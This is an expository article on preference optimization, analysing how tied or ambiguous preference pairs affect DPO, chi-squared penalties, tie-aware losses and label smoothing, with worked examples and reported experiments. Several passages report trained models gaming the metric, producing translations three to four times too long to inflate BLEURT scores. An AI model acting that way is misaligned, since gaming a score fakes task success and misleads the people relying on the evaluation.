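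Judges can also disagree with the reference policy. If 60% prefer A and beta is 1, the odds in favor of B fall from 4:1 to 2.7:1, so the optimal policy still usually gives B even though most judges prefer A. With beta at 0.1, the odds become 14:1 in favor of A. The two answers are equally likely when beta is about 0.29. GX-Chen and colleagues regard beta's real role as determining whether a likely response with a lower reward beats an unlikely one with a higher reward.

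*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) use beta for the inverse of the penalty coefficient, so a large beta in those papers means a weak penalty.

### Uncertainty about the reward

The formula takes $p$ as known. In practice developers estimate it, and the optimum ignores how reliable the estimate is. Suppose that 3 of 5 judges prefer B on one pair and 600 of 1,000 prefer B on another. Fitted separately, both pairs get an estimate of 60%, and with beta at 0.1 the odds of B rise from 4:1 to 231:1 in both. Shrinking the margins first, using the prior from the earlier worked examples (mean 0, variance 1), would raise the odds only to about 37:1 for the first pair but leave them close to 231:1 for the second.

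*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) criticizes both DPO and the older method with a separate reward model for treating the estimated reward as if it were perfect. Both methods favor a response with a slightly higher estimated reward, even if that estimate is much less certain.

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything out, so an action that looks good because of a few lucky records will keep looking good. The standard remedy is pessimism, which means scoring each action by a low but still plausible value of its reward. If one action's reward is 0.6 give or take 0.4, and another's is 0.5 give or take 0.1, a greedy algorithm picks the first and a pessimistic one picks the second.

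With pessimism, the data need to cover only one good policy, whereas algorithms without it generally need data that cover every policy they might choose. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) measures this coverage by comparing how often the good policy takes an action in a given situation with how often the dataset contains that action in that situation, and calls the largest such ratio $C^*$. With $n$ recorded episodes, the pessimistic algorithm's shortfall against the good policy is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C^*/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors and the size of the problem.

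A KL penalty looks like pessimism, since it discourages responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that it is too weak for the job. They add a penalty on the chi-squared divergence,

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac12\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2$$

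which grows with the probability ratio itself, where KL grows only with its logarithm. If a response goes from 1% to 50%, it contributes about 2 to the KL divergence and about 12 to the chi-squared divergence.

When the training pairs come from the reference policy, the reward model is accurate on that policy's typical responses. Huang and colleagues show that the model's error on another policy's responses is at most about $\sqrt{1+D_{\chi^2}}$ times as large. They therefore penalize the chi-squared divergence, which discourages the policy from producing responses whose reward estimates may be wrong. Their method, $\chi$PO, needs only a small change to DPO's code. It replaces $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in the margin with $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}+\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and clips very large margins.

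They construct an example in which this matters a great deal. The reference policy gives 50% to a decent response with reward 1/2, 40% to a worthless one, and 5% each to two rare responses. One rare response is excellent (reward 1) and the other is worthless (reward 0), and the learner doesn't know which is which. In about one dataset of ten comparisons in eight, neither rare response appears. The data then fit both possibilities equally well, and the learner may settle on the wrong one. If that happens with beta at 0.1, the formulas of Huang and colleagues give the following:

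| Response | Reference policy | DPO | $\chi$PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Worthless, mistaken for excellent | 5% | 94% | 26% |

So DPO almost abandons a response it has evidence about for one that nobody ever compared.

Their experiments support this. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize posts, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline. With beta at 0.05 and one pass over the data, a common setup, $\chi$PO won 56.5% of the time and DPO 55.8%, a difference well within the noise. After four passes, $\chi$PO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. With beta at 0.005, DPO won 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while $\chi$PO stayed above 50%. The experiments cover only one small model and one task, but the drop in DPO's win rate at the lower beta is far too large to be noise.

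The chi-squared penalty still doesn't respond to ambiguity from split or scarce votes. It measures uncertainty by how rare a response is under the reference policy, so it treats 3 votes out of 5 and 600 out of 1,000 alike. In the egg example, with 60% of judges preferring B and beta at 0.1, it would move the odds from 4 to 1 to about 72 to 1 in both cases. On an exact tie, it has the same effect as the KL penalty, because equal rewards imply equal probability ratios, which leave the reference odds unchanged.

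It also depends on the training pairs resembling the reference policy's own responses, and often they don't. Barla and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of models including GPT-4. Their alternative, PEPO, splits the preference data into parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each. It then combines them into a policy that gives a response high probability only if every separate policy does. PEPO thus uses disagreement between the policies instead of an explicit measure of uncertainty. Barla and colleagues report consistent improvements over DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

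### The argument for implicit conservatism

One can now state the argument that ambiguous feedback keeps a model close to its base as four premises:

1. Ambiguous feedback gives an estimated margin near zero.
2. A zero margin leaves the reference odds unchanged at the optimum.
3. Training comes close to that optimum.
4. Holding the odds on the compared pairs holds the model's behavior elsewhere.

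Only the second is a theorem. It is the odds formula with $p = 0.5$, and it holds whenever beta is positive and the reference policy gives both responses nonzero probability. The others are claims about data and training, and each could be false in a given run.

The estimated margin is "near zero" only if it is small compared with beta, since a margin of $m$ changes the odds by a factor of $e^{m/\beta}$. This is a demanding standard. If people are evenly divided on the egg answers and a hundred of them vote, the result will be at least as lopsided as 55 to 45 more than a third of the time. With beta at 0.1, a 55 to 45 result moves the odds from 4 to 1 for B to 30 to 1 for B if it favors B, or to almost 2 to 1 for A if it favors A. A single vote is even less reliable, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues warn against reading one judge's choice as a unanimous preference, for which the formula gives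 infinite odds.

A neural network doesn't fit each pair separately, so errors like these may average out across similar pairs. To check whether they do, a developer can collect many fresh votes on a sample of pairs that had one label each, keep the pairs where the votes split about evenly, and look at the margins that the reward model or the DPO policy assigns to them. If the typical absolute size of those margins is comparable to beta or larger, the premise is false for that dataset. A signed average could be zero even if every pair had moved. Pairs that nobody compared need a separate check, since the example of Huang and colleagues shows that a fitted reward can be wrong by a full point on such pairs.

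Whether training comes close to the optimum is harder to establish. Algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method) only approximate the objective, and nobody can compute $\pi^*$ for a whole language model. There is a useful identity, though:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

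The left side is the penalized reward, which developers can estimate from samples. Since $\beta\log Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* uses penalized reward to compare how close different training methods get to the optimum. The comparison is only relative because $Z$ is unknown, so a policy whose penalized reward has stopped improving may still be far from $\pi^*$.

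Individual pairs allow a better test, because the odds formula predicts where each pair should end up. Chen, Malladi and colleagues used it to predict how often an ideally trained model would give the preferred response the higher probability. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, a public chat model, the prediction was between 90% and 100%, depending on beta, but the actual figure was 42%. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO. At the point of lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly.

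That is strong evidence against the premise for pairs with a clear winner, but weaker evidence against it for ties. An evenly split pair starts training at its optimum, so only updates from other pairs can move it away. A set of evenly split pairs whose margins were far from zero at the end of the run would refute the premise for ties. Where clear pairs fall short of their targets, incomplete training, not ambiguity, keeps the model closer to its base.

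The last premise generalizes from the compared pairs to everything else the model does. The odds between two responses don't determine their combined probability. Suppose the reference policy gives B 40%, A 10% and all other answers 50%. A trained policy that gives them 4%, 1% and 95% keeps the 4 to 1 odds between B and A, but it has moved 45 percentage points of probability to other answers. Extending the premise to other prompts requires a further inference, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues say that their theory describes only the preference data used in training.

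A developer could test this premise by training one policy with the ambiguous pairs and one without, confirming that the odds on those pairs had held steady, and then sampling freely from both policies on prompts outside the preference data. If the two had moved equally far from the reference policy on those prompts, then keeping the odds steady on the ambiguous pairs would not have constrained the policy's behavior elsewhere.

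## What tied pairs do in direct preference optimization

A developer can enter a tied pair in the DPO data twice, once with each response as the winner. For the egg answers, one record then has B beating A and the other has A beating B. If $m$ is the reward margin of B over A, the average loss over the two records is

$$\ell(m)=-\frac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]=\log\big(2\cosh(m/2)\big)\approx\log 2+\frac{m^2}{8}$$

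The second form follows from $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)=1/(e^{m/2}+e^{-m/2})^2$, and the approximation holds for small margins. At a margin of 1, the loss is 0.120 above its minimum of $\log 2$, and the approximation gives 0.125. At a margin of 4, the loss is 1.33 above its minimum, but the approximation gives 2. It is too large because the loss grows only like $|m|/2$ at large margins.

The quadratic term is the same as in the earlier approximation for a single vote. The linear terms of the two opposite votes cancel.

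### How a tie pushes back

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues derive that the gradient of the tie loss with respect to the margin is $\frac12\tanh(m/2)$. This gradient is zero at the reference policy, so training that starts there and uses only balanced ties would not change the policy.

Suppose that training on clear pairs about rice has raised the margin of B over A to 1. The record in which A wins pushes the margin down with a strength of 0.73, while the record in which B wins pushes it up with a strength of 0.27. On average, the two records push the margin down with a strength of 0.23. This push grows with the margin but never exceeds 0.5, so enough clear pairs can outweigh it.

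The method in *Selective Tie Learning* saves computation by skipping ties that would have little effect. It runs ordinary DPO first, measures the margin of each candidate tie, and trains only on the ties with the largest absolute margins.

Developers can also give each tie one randomly chosen winner. The expected gradient is the same, although each record then pushes the model toward one of the two responses. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends either kind of label and notes that neither requires changing the DPO loss.

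### A quadratic penalty supplied by data

The restraint is easiest to analyze in a log-linear policy. There, the log probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as its length or whether it contains a tip, minus a normalizing constant. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ the weights of the reference policy and $d$ the difference between the features of two tied responses. The constants cancel within a pair, so the margin is $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})^\top d$. Putting this into the approximation and averaging over all ties gives

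$$\log 2+\frac{\beta^2}{8}\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})^\top T\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}),\qquad T=\mathbb{E}\big[dd^\top\big]$$

This is a ridge penalty centered on the reference policy's weights instead of zero. The matrix $T$ determines its strength in each direction. If tied responses never differ in some feature, the penalty on that feature's weight is zero.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive the corresponding gradient for any set of pairs. Near the reference policy it is

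$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu+\frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\mu$ is the average feature difference between winner and loser, and $\Sigma$ is the average of the difference multiplied by its own transpose. The first term moves the weights toward the features of winners, and the second pulls them back. With balanced ties $\mu$ is zero, which leaves only the pull back.

In a simple example, every clear pair has one response with a tip and one without, and one response with a warm tone and one with a cool tone. The response with the tip wins 60% of the time, and so does the warm one. In half of the pairs, the same response has both the tip and the warm tone. Setting the gradient to zero gives each feature a margin of about 0.4. With beta at 0.1, that margin multiplies a warm answer's odds against an equally helpful cool one by $e^{4}$, or about 55.

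Now add an equal number of balanced ties between responses that differ only in warmth. The margin for warmth falls to 0.2 and its factor to about 7, while the margin for tips stays at 0.4. Doubling beta instead would have reduced both factors from 55 to 7. (This is why ties can suppress features that merely correlate with quality.)

The ties can also move the policy further in a direction they don't cover. Suppose the two features are on the same side in three quarters of the clear pairs, and each wins 65% of the time. Without ties, each again has a margin of 0.40. The same ties reduce the margin for warmth to 0.17 but raise the margin for tips to 0.51, because tips now account for some of the wins that warmth accounted for before. Even in this simple model, adding ties doesn't guarantee a lower KL divergence.

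The approximation requires small margins, and a neural network can change its features as well as their weights. The LessWrong post gives a reason to expect the picture to hold roughly anyway, since light fine-tuning may mostly reweight features that a model already represents. In practice, margins often grow well beyond 1, where a tied pair pulls the margin toward zero with nearly constant strength, as a penalty on the absolute margin would.

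### Reference odds versus equal odds

A tie in DPO keeps the egg answers at their reference odds of 4 to 1 rather than training the model to give both equally often. If the reference policy gave one of two equally good answers 99 times as often as the other, a tie would preserve that imbalance.

Losses without a reference policy behave differently. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Danqi Chen introduced in 2024, replaces the log ratio to the reference policy with the response's average log probability per token, and requires the winner to be ahead by a fixed amount. With a balanced tie, the fixed amounts cancel, and the loss is lowest when both responses have the same average log probability. If the egg answers had the same length, training on the tie would move their odds from 4 to 1 toward 1 to 1, starting from the first step. (If the lengths differ, the target is equal probability per token,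 which makes the longer answer less likely overall.)

*Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) works through a similar case. A model takes one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The winners and losers both come from this distribution, so the labels contain no real preference. The first action beats the second in 9% of pairs and loses to it in another 9%. On these pairs, the optimum is 50% for each action under a reference-free loss, and the reference policy's own probabilities under a loss relative to that policy. The paper's method still uses the reference-free loss, since it isn't obvious which policy should serve as the reference, and adds direct imitation of a stronger model, which works against the push toward equal probabilities.

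Uninformative pairs have a conservative effect in DPO because the loss measures rewards relative to the reference policy. Under SimPO, the same pairs can make a model's answers more varied.

### Models with a third outcome

Instead of entering a tie as two opposite wins, developers can use a model of judges that includes ties as an outcome. With $\alpha$ as the judge's threshold of perception, the probabilities in Rao and Kupper's model are

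$$P(B\succ A)=\sigma(m-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{tie})=(e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(m-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

Davidson's model from 1970 starts from a different requirement, that the ratio of B's wins to A's wins should be $e^m$, exactly as in Bradley-Terry. He adds that the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. This gives

$$P(B\succ A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}+2\nu e^{-m/2}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=2\nu e^{-m/2}\,P(B\succ A)$$

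where $\nu$ controls how common ties are. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) writes $\nu$ in place of $2\nu$, so values of the parameter need converting between papers.

Chen, Yang and colleagues put these two models in place of Bradley-Terry in DPO and call the results DPO-RK and DPO-D. Both losses use the same margin as DPO, measured against the reference policy. They set $\alpha=\log 3$ and $\nu=1$, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. With these settings the models predict the following:

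| Model | Margin | B wins | Tie | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Davidson | 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Rao-Kupper | 2 | 71% | 25% | 4% |
| Davidson | 2 | 53% | 39% | 7% |

On a tied pair, DPO-RK and DPO-D both push the margin toward zero. For a small margin $m$, the push is $3m/8$ in DPO-RK and $m/8$ in DPO-D, compared with $m/4$ for a balanced tie in plain DPO. But both losses push harder than plain DPO on pairs with a clear winner. At a margin of 2, that push is 0.29 in DPO-RK and 0.27 in DPO-D, compared with 0.12 in plain DPO. Switching to a tie-aware loss therefore doesn't always make training more conservative.

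The choice of model also changes how conservative an effect the same votes have. Suppose 30 of 100 judges prefer B, 20 prefer A and 50 declare a tie. The reference odds are 4 to 1 in favor of B, and beta is 0.1.

| Treatment of the 50 ties | Best margin | New odds in favor of B |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.41 | 231 to 1 |
| Half a win for each side | 0.20 | 30 to 1 |
| DPO-RK | 0.27 | 57 to 1 |
| DPO-D | 0.40 | 221 to 1 |

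Davidson's model gives almost the same answer as dropping the ties, while counting them as half-wins shrinks the margin most. Chen and colleagues extend the odds formula to DPO-D and show that the ideal policy depends on the ratio of wins to losses, which here is 1.5 with or without the ties. In DPO-D, ties provide evidence about pairs that produced only ties and restrain margins that would otherwise drift.

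### The first test

Chen and colleagues tested these losses on two translation tasks and one summarization task. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence with BLOOMZ-mt, a 7-billion-parameter model, and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one. The best and worst translations formed the clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed the tied pair. This produced about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each kind for French to English, so half of the combined data were ties.

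For summarization they used Pythia-2.8B and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human comparisons of summaries. TL;DR has no tie labels, so they first trained a model with ordinary DPO. For each post, they then labeled the pair of summaries with the smallest margin under that model as a tie. This yielded about 14,000 ties, which they report as 15.3% of the data in one place and an eighth in another. The DPO model failed to separate these pairs, but people might well have had a clear preference in some of them.

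In all three tasks, each tied pair kept a winner label. In translation, the winner was the response with the slightly higher BLEURT score. The plain DPO runs therefore used forced choices on near-ties rather than balanced ties, and the theory above applies only if the model can predict those labels little better than chance.

They trained with a range of values for beta, with and without the tied pairs, and used 256 samples on test prompts to estimate KL divergence. On Chinese translation, ties lowered the KL divergence of plain DPO by 47% to 71% at all nine values of beta used in both sets of runs. With beta at 0.5, for example, it fell from 51.0 to 15.5. Without ties, it was still 29.0 at a beta of 1.55. The runs with ties included all the clear pairs from the other runs, so the lower KL divergence didn't come from less training on clear preferences. This is fairly direct evidence of implicit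 conservatism.

The other two tasks give weaker support. On French translation, KL divergence fell at five of seven values of beta, but rose from 16.7 to 22.0 at beta = 0.5 and from 13.8 to 17.0 at beta = 0.7. On summarization, it fell at five of six values and rose from 5.8 to 7.6 at beta = 0.5. All runs used a single random seed, so some of these increases may be noise. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller effect on summarization to that task's smaller share of ties. That is plausible, but the model and the method of finding ties also differ between the tasks, and nobody varied the share of ties within one task.

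The KL figures come from text that the models generated on new prompts, so they support the premise that holding the odds steady on tied pairs also restrains behavior elsewhere, at least within one task.

The effect on quality was less favorable. The table shows each method's best score and the lowest KL divergence at which it reached that score. The translation scores are BLEURT, and the summarization scores are win rates against human-written summaries, judged by a ranking model called PairRM.

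| Training | Chinese to English | French to English | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 61.6 | 74.8 | 37.5% |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (KL 29.0) | 76.5 (KL 10.7) | 71.5% (KL 57.1) |
| DPO with ties | 66.6 (KL 18.2) | 76.4 (KL 8.5) | 69.5% (KL 70.7) |
| DPO-RK with ties | 67.1 (KL 11.7) | 76.6 (KL 13.3) | 68.0% (KL 12.5) |
| DPO-D with ties | 67.1 (KL 13.3) | 76.6 (KL 10.3) | 71.5% (KL 54.1) |

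The table leaves out runs in which the model gamed the metric. The most extreme was DPO on clear Chinese pairs with beta at 0.1. It had the highest BLEURT score, 67.7, but its translations were three times as long as the human ones, and its score on COMET, another translation metric, was well below the reference policy's. Its KL divergence was 174. Adding ties at the same beta reduced the KL divergence to 51 and the length to 1.16 times that of the human translations.

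Chen and colleagues conclude that adding ties to plain DPO hurts task performance. The best scores support this, but the loss is small in translation, at half a point for Chinese and a tenth of a point for French. With beta between 0.2 and 0.4, the Chinese runs with ties scored slightly higher on BLEURT than those without, although their translations were longer. The loss is clearer in summarization, where the win rate with beta at 0.1 fell from 62.5% to 57.4%.

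The tie-aware losses did best on Chinese translation, where DPO-RK matched the top score of plain DPO at 40% of the KL divergence. In summarization, they moved further from the reference policy than plain DPO on clear pairs at every shared value of beta. With beta at 0.1, the KL divergence was 27 for plain DPO, 41 for DPO-RK and 54 for DPO-D. They still scored better at a given KL divergence. At about 12.5, both won about 68% of comparisons, while plain DPO on clear pairs won 63.7% at 10 and 62.5% at 27. With only 256 summaries per run, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the ranking of the methods is less certain in summarization than in Chinese translation.

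The tie-aware losses also didn't always prevent the model from gaming the metric. On French, the model trained with DPO-D at a beta of 0.5 produced translations more than four times as long as the human translations. With DPO-RK, translations grew longer as beta increased from 0.8 to 1.2, although a higher beta should have restrained the model more.

### Margins on tied pairs

During training on Chinese translation with beta at 0.7, the margins on tied pairs hardly grew in the direction of their labels, while the loss on those pairs went up. Both can happen if the labels are nearly random and the margins spread out in both directions. The average margin then stays near zero, but the average tie loss increases by about an eighth of the mean squared margin.

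The summarization data also suggest that the labels on tied pairs were close to random. Chen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair and trained with plain DPO again. The win rate went from 58.6% to 60.9%, a difference within the noise.

Clear pairs also gained much smaller margins when the data included ties. This spillover through shared parameters probably explains both the lower KL divergence and the weaker performance.

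The team then measured margins on 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 tied pairs of Chinese translations that no model had trained on. The table gives the mean and standard deviation:

| Training | Clear pairs, beta = 0.1 | Tied pairs, beta = 0.1 | Tied pairs, beta = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 0.4 ± 7.9 |
| DPO with ties | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 0.2 ± 2.7 |
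| DPO-RK with ties | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 0.0 ± 1.7 |
| DPO-D with ties | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | 0.0 ± 2.4 |

The means for tied pairs are close to zero in every row, so the standard deviations are more informative. A model trained only on clear pairs assigned most unseen ties a preference probability near 0 or 1, so it strongly favored one response even though the two had almost identical scores. Training on ties cut the standard deviation by about two thirds in plain DPO and by more in the tie-aware versions.

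But the policies still didn't keep the reference odds on these pairs. A margin of $m$ changes the log odds by $m/\beta$. With beta at 0.1, one standard deviation of the margin changes the log odds by 48 in plain DPO with ties and by 13 in DPO-RK, and a change of 13 shifts the odds by a factor of more than 400,000. With beta at 1, one standard deviation in DPO-RK still shifts the odds by a factor of about 5. These figures are for whole translations because the odds formula applies to whole responses, and the change per token is much smaller. Ties greatly reduced the drift on unseen near-ties, but a large drift remained.

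The team also used the margins to sort unseen pairs into wins and ties under the Rao-Kupper model. With beta at 0.1, DPO trained on clear pairs recognized 87% of the clear pairs and 33% of the ties. Adding ties to the training data changed these figures to 72% and 62%, and DPO-RK reached 75% and 72%. So plain DPO learned something from the ties about which differences don't matter, even though they weren't labeled as ties, but it became worse at recognizing clear pairs.

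### Later tests

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, use the same win and tie probabilities as DPO-RK but a lower threshold, $\alpha=0.5$, at which two equally good responses tie about 24% of the time. They criticize DPO because a record with a single winner still updates the policy when the margin is zero. This is true of one record, but they don't account for updates cancelling out across many near-ties, which Chen and colleagues appear to have seen.

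They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, counting two responses as tied if they had the same quality score. The share of ties was 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%, and the total was fixed, so each tie replaced a clear pair. On MT-Bench, which here used GPT-4 Turbo to grade conversations on a ten-point scale, the scores were as follows:

| Model and loss | No ties | 10% ties | 20% ties | 30% ties |
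|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 6.46 | 6.35 | 6.20 | 6.14 |
| Mistral-7B, TODO | 6.74 | 6.62 | 6.41 | 6.24 |
| Llama 3-8B, DPO | 6.69 | 6.52 | 6.73 | 6.71 |
| Llama 3-8B, TODO | 6.74 | 6.67 | 6.91 | 6.69 |

TODO's advantage on Mistral is largest with no ties in the data. Its tie loss is never used there, so the advantage must come from the threshold, which increases the loss's gradient on clear pairs. On Llama, TODO did best with 20% ties, but the scores show no obvious pattern as the share of ties changes. Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral on human votes from Chatbot Arena. With 17% ties in the data, TODO identified the preferred response in 78.5% of test pairs, compared with 76.3% for both DPO and SimPO. Without ties, TODO reached 76.8% and DPO 77.5%. These results are better evidence that a tie-aware loss can learn from ties, in this case ones labeled by people. But the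 paper's main results are accuracies and benchmark scores, not KL divergences, so they don't test whether ties keep a model near its reference policy.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applies a Bradley-Terry model with ties to reward learning, on the grounds that ignoring ties distorts estimates of preference strength. With a separate reward model, a tie would restrain the policy only indirectly, by bringing the rewards for the two responses closer together before the policy trains on them.

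In the extended version of their work, published at NeurIPS in 2025, Chen and colleagues report gains over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. Their conference presentation describes two new ways of finding ties. In translation, two responses tie if different metrics rank them in opposite orders. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a tie is a random pair of solutions to a problem that the model solved in all eight attempts. When used to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which initially solved 70.9% of the test problems, the tie-aware losses did better than DPO. The team attributes this to the model keeping more of the answers it already got right, which fits with ties holding the policy near its reference on problems it can already solve. No independent team seems to have repeated the KL measurements.

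## When ambiguous pairs move the model away from the base

A balanced tie keeps a pair at its reference odds. Most preference datasets contain few balanced ties because they record only one winner for each pair. Ambiguous pairs labeled this way can move a model far from the base. They can produce margins far from zero, create an optimum that training never approaches, or change behavior on prompts unlike any in the data. Each of these outcomes violates one of the premises behind implicit conservatism.

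### A single label on a near-tie

When a judge sees no difference between the two egg answers but has to click one, an infinite margin minimizes the DPO loss for that record. Azar and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that no value of beta prevents this, since an infinite margin divided by beta is still infinite.

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) extend the point to whole datasets. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for every response. They prove that minimizing the DPO loss then drives the odds of every winner against its loser to infinity. Beta affects only how fast the odds grow.

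Public datasets come close to the first assumption. After removing ties, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) found in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that all but one of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 have a single pair of responses, as do 22,112 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3. A language model doesn't have a separate parameter for each response, but Fisch and colleagues argue that with billions of parameters and one or a few labels per pair, the assumption is more realistic than it looks.

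Extra votes make the margin finite only if the judges disagree. If $k$ of $n$ judges choose B, the loss is lowest at $m=\log\frac{k}{n-k}$, which is infinite if they are unanimous. The table compares this margin with the shrunken estimate from the earlier examples (prior mean 0, variance 1). The last column gives the chance of each split, in either direction, if each judge is equally likely to choose either answer.

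| Votes for B | Margin that minimizes the loss | Shrunken margin | Chance of this split on a true tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | infinite | 0.40 | 100% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 75% |
| 3 of 3 | infinite | 0.88 | 25% |
| 4 of 5 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 31% |
| 5 of 5 | infinite | 1.18 | 6% |

Three judges with no real preference between two responses will all agree by chance a quarter of the time. When they do, DPO aims for an infinite margin, while a statistician with this prior would stop at 0.88.

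In practice the margin $m$ stays finite because training ends. Once the margin is large, its gradient is roughly $e^{-m}$ in size, so under plain gradient descent each further increase of 2.3 takes about ten times as many steps as the last. If a model is still near its reference policy on single-label near-ties at the end of a run, it is far from its optimum on them, and it has stayed near the reference because of early stopping rather than implicit conservatism.

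A weak preference can also be unanimous. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3 by hiding one annotator's judgment and predicting it from the others. When the others agreed on the winner but mostly called it only slightly better, the hidden annotator picked the same winner 96% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because HelpSteer3 keeps only the most consistent judgments for each pair. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a difference from how often judges agree on the winner. If every judge finds B very slightly better than A, the model assigns B an infinite margin, just as it would if every judge chose B because A was dangerous.

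### Shared parameters and memorized labels

Deng and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion about noisy labels. They model the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features and add a random error to each judgment. They show that the fitted weights shrink toward zero when the errors are small compared with the true margins. If the errors are so large that every label is a coin flip, weights of zero fit the data well. For example, if many similar pairs have a true margin of 2, judges prefer the better response 88% of the time. If a fifth of the labels then flip at random, that rate falls to 73% and the best-fitting margin falls to about 1.

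The two results differ because they assume different policies. In Deng and colleagues' model, all pairs share the same weights, so careless clicks in opposite directions on similar pairs tend to cancel. The policy that Fisch and colleagues analyze can fit every click separately. A large network can partly average over similar pairs and partly fit individual clicks. With one pass over the data, it has little chance to memorize individual labels, so the shrinkage result is probably the better guide. The Chinese translation runs with tied pairs are consistent with this, since the margins hardly grew in the direction of the near-random labels. Fisch and colleagues' result becomes more relevant with repeated passes.

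### Label smoothing

Label smoothing makes the best margin finite by treating every label as slightly uncertain. The developer picks a small number $\varepsilon$ and trains on

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

as if a share $\varepsilon$ of judges had preferred the loser. The loss is lowest at $m=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.2 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. Mitchell proposed this version of DPO in 2023, and it is usually called conservative DPO.

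Label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is conservative only compared with an infinite margin. Its target margin is 2.2, which at a beta of 0.1 multiplies the base model's odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. Lowering the target to 0.40, the shrunken margin for one vote, would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.4. But the same $\varepsilon$ applies to every pair, so it would also hold the margin at 0.4 on pairs where one answer is dangerous. Shrinkage avoids this because it depends on how many judges voted.

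*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) includes conservative DPO as a baseline for three trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, each tested on seven benchmarks. As judged by a separate reward model, conservative DPO's answers beat plain DPO's less than half the time in 18 of the 21 comparisons. A policy that moved less from the base might well lose such comparisons, but win rates don't measure how far a policy moved.

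### When both responses become less likely

An infinite margin doesn't determine which responses the policy makes likely. In the setting of Fisch and colleagues, a policy minimizes the loss if it gives every loser a probability of zero and every winner any positive probability. A policy that almost never produces either egg answer can therefore be optimal.

A small example shows how training can lead there. Suppose that the egg answers differ only in how many practical tips they contain, and that the policy has a single weight for the number of tips. The judge prefers B, with one tip, to A, with none. A third answer, C, has three tips and appears in no pair. Increasing the weight by 1 gives the following:

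| Answer | Tips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (loser) | 0 | 30% | 3% |
| B (winner) | 1 | 30% | 9% |
| C (not in the data) | 3 | 40% | 88% |

The odds of B against A have grown by a factor of 2.7, in line with the label, but B is less than a third as likely as before. With beta at 0.1, this change corresponds to a margin of only 0.1, so label smoothing with $\varepsilon=0.1$ would not prevent it.

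B becomes less likely because the part of the DPO update that lowers A outweighs the part that raises B. The average answer has 1.5 tips. B has fewer, so raising B alone would slightly reduce the weight. A is further below the average, so lowering A increases the weight three times as strongly. The net increase makes B less likely, since B is also below the average. If B had two tips, the average would be 1.8, and B's probability would rise at first because B would start above it. The winner's probability is more likely to fall when the winner resembles the loser, because two similar responses are more likely to be on the same side of the average.

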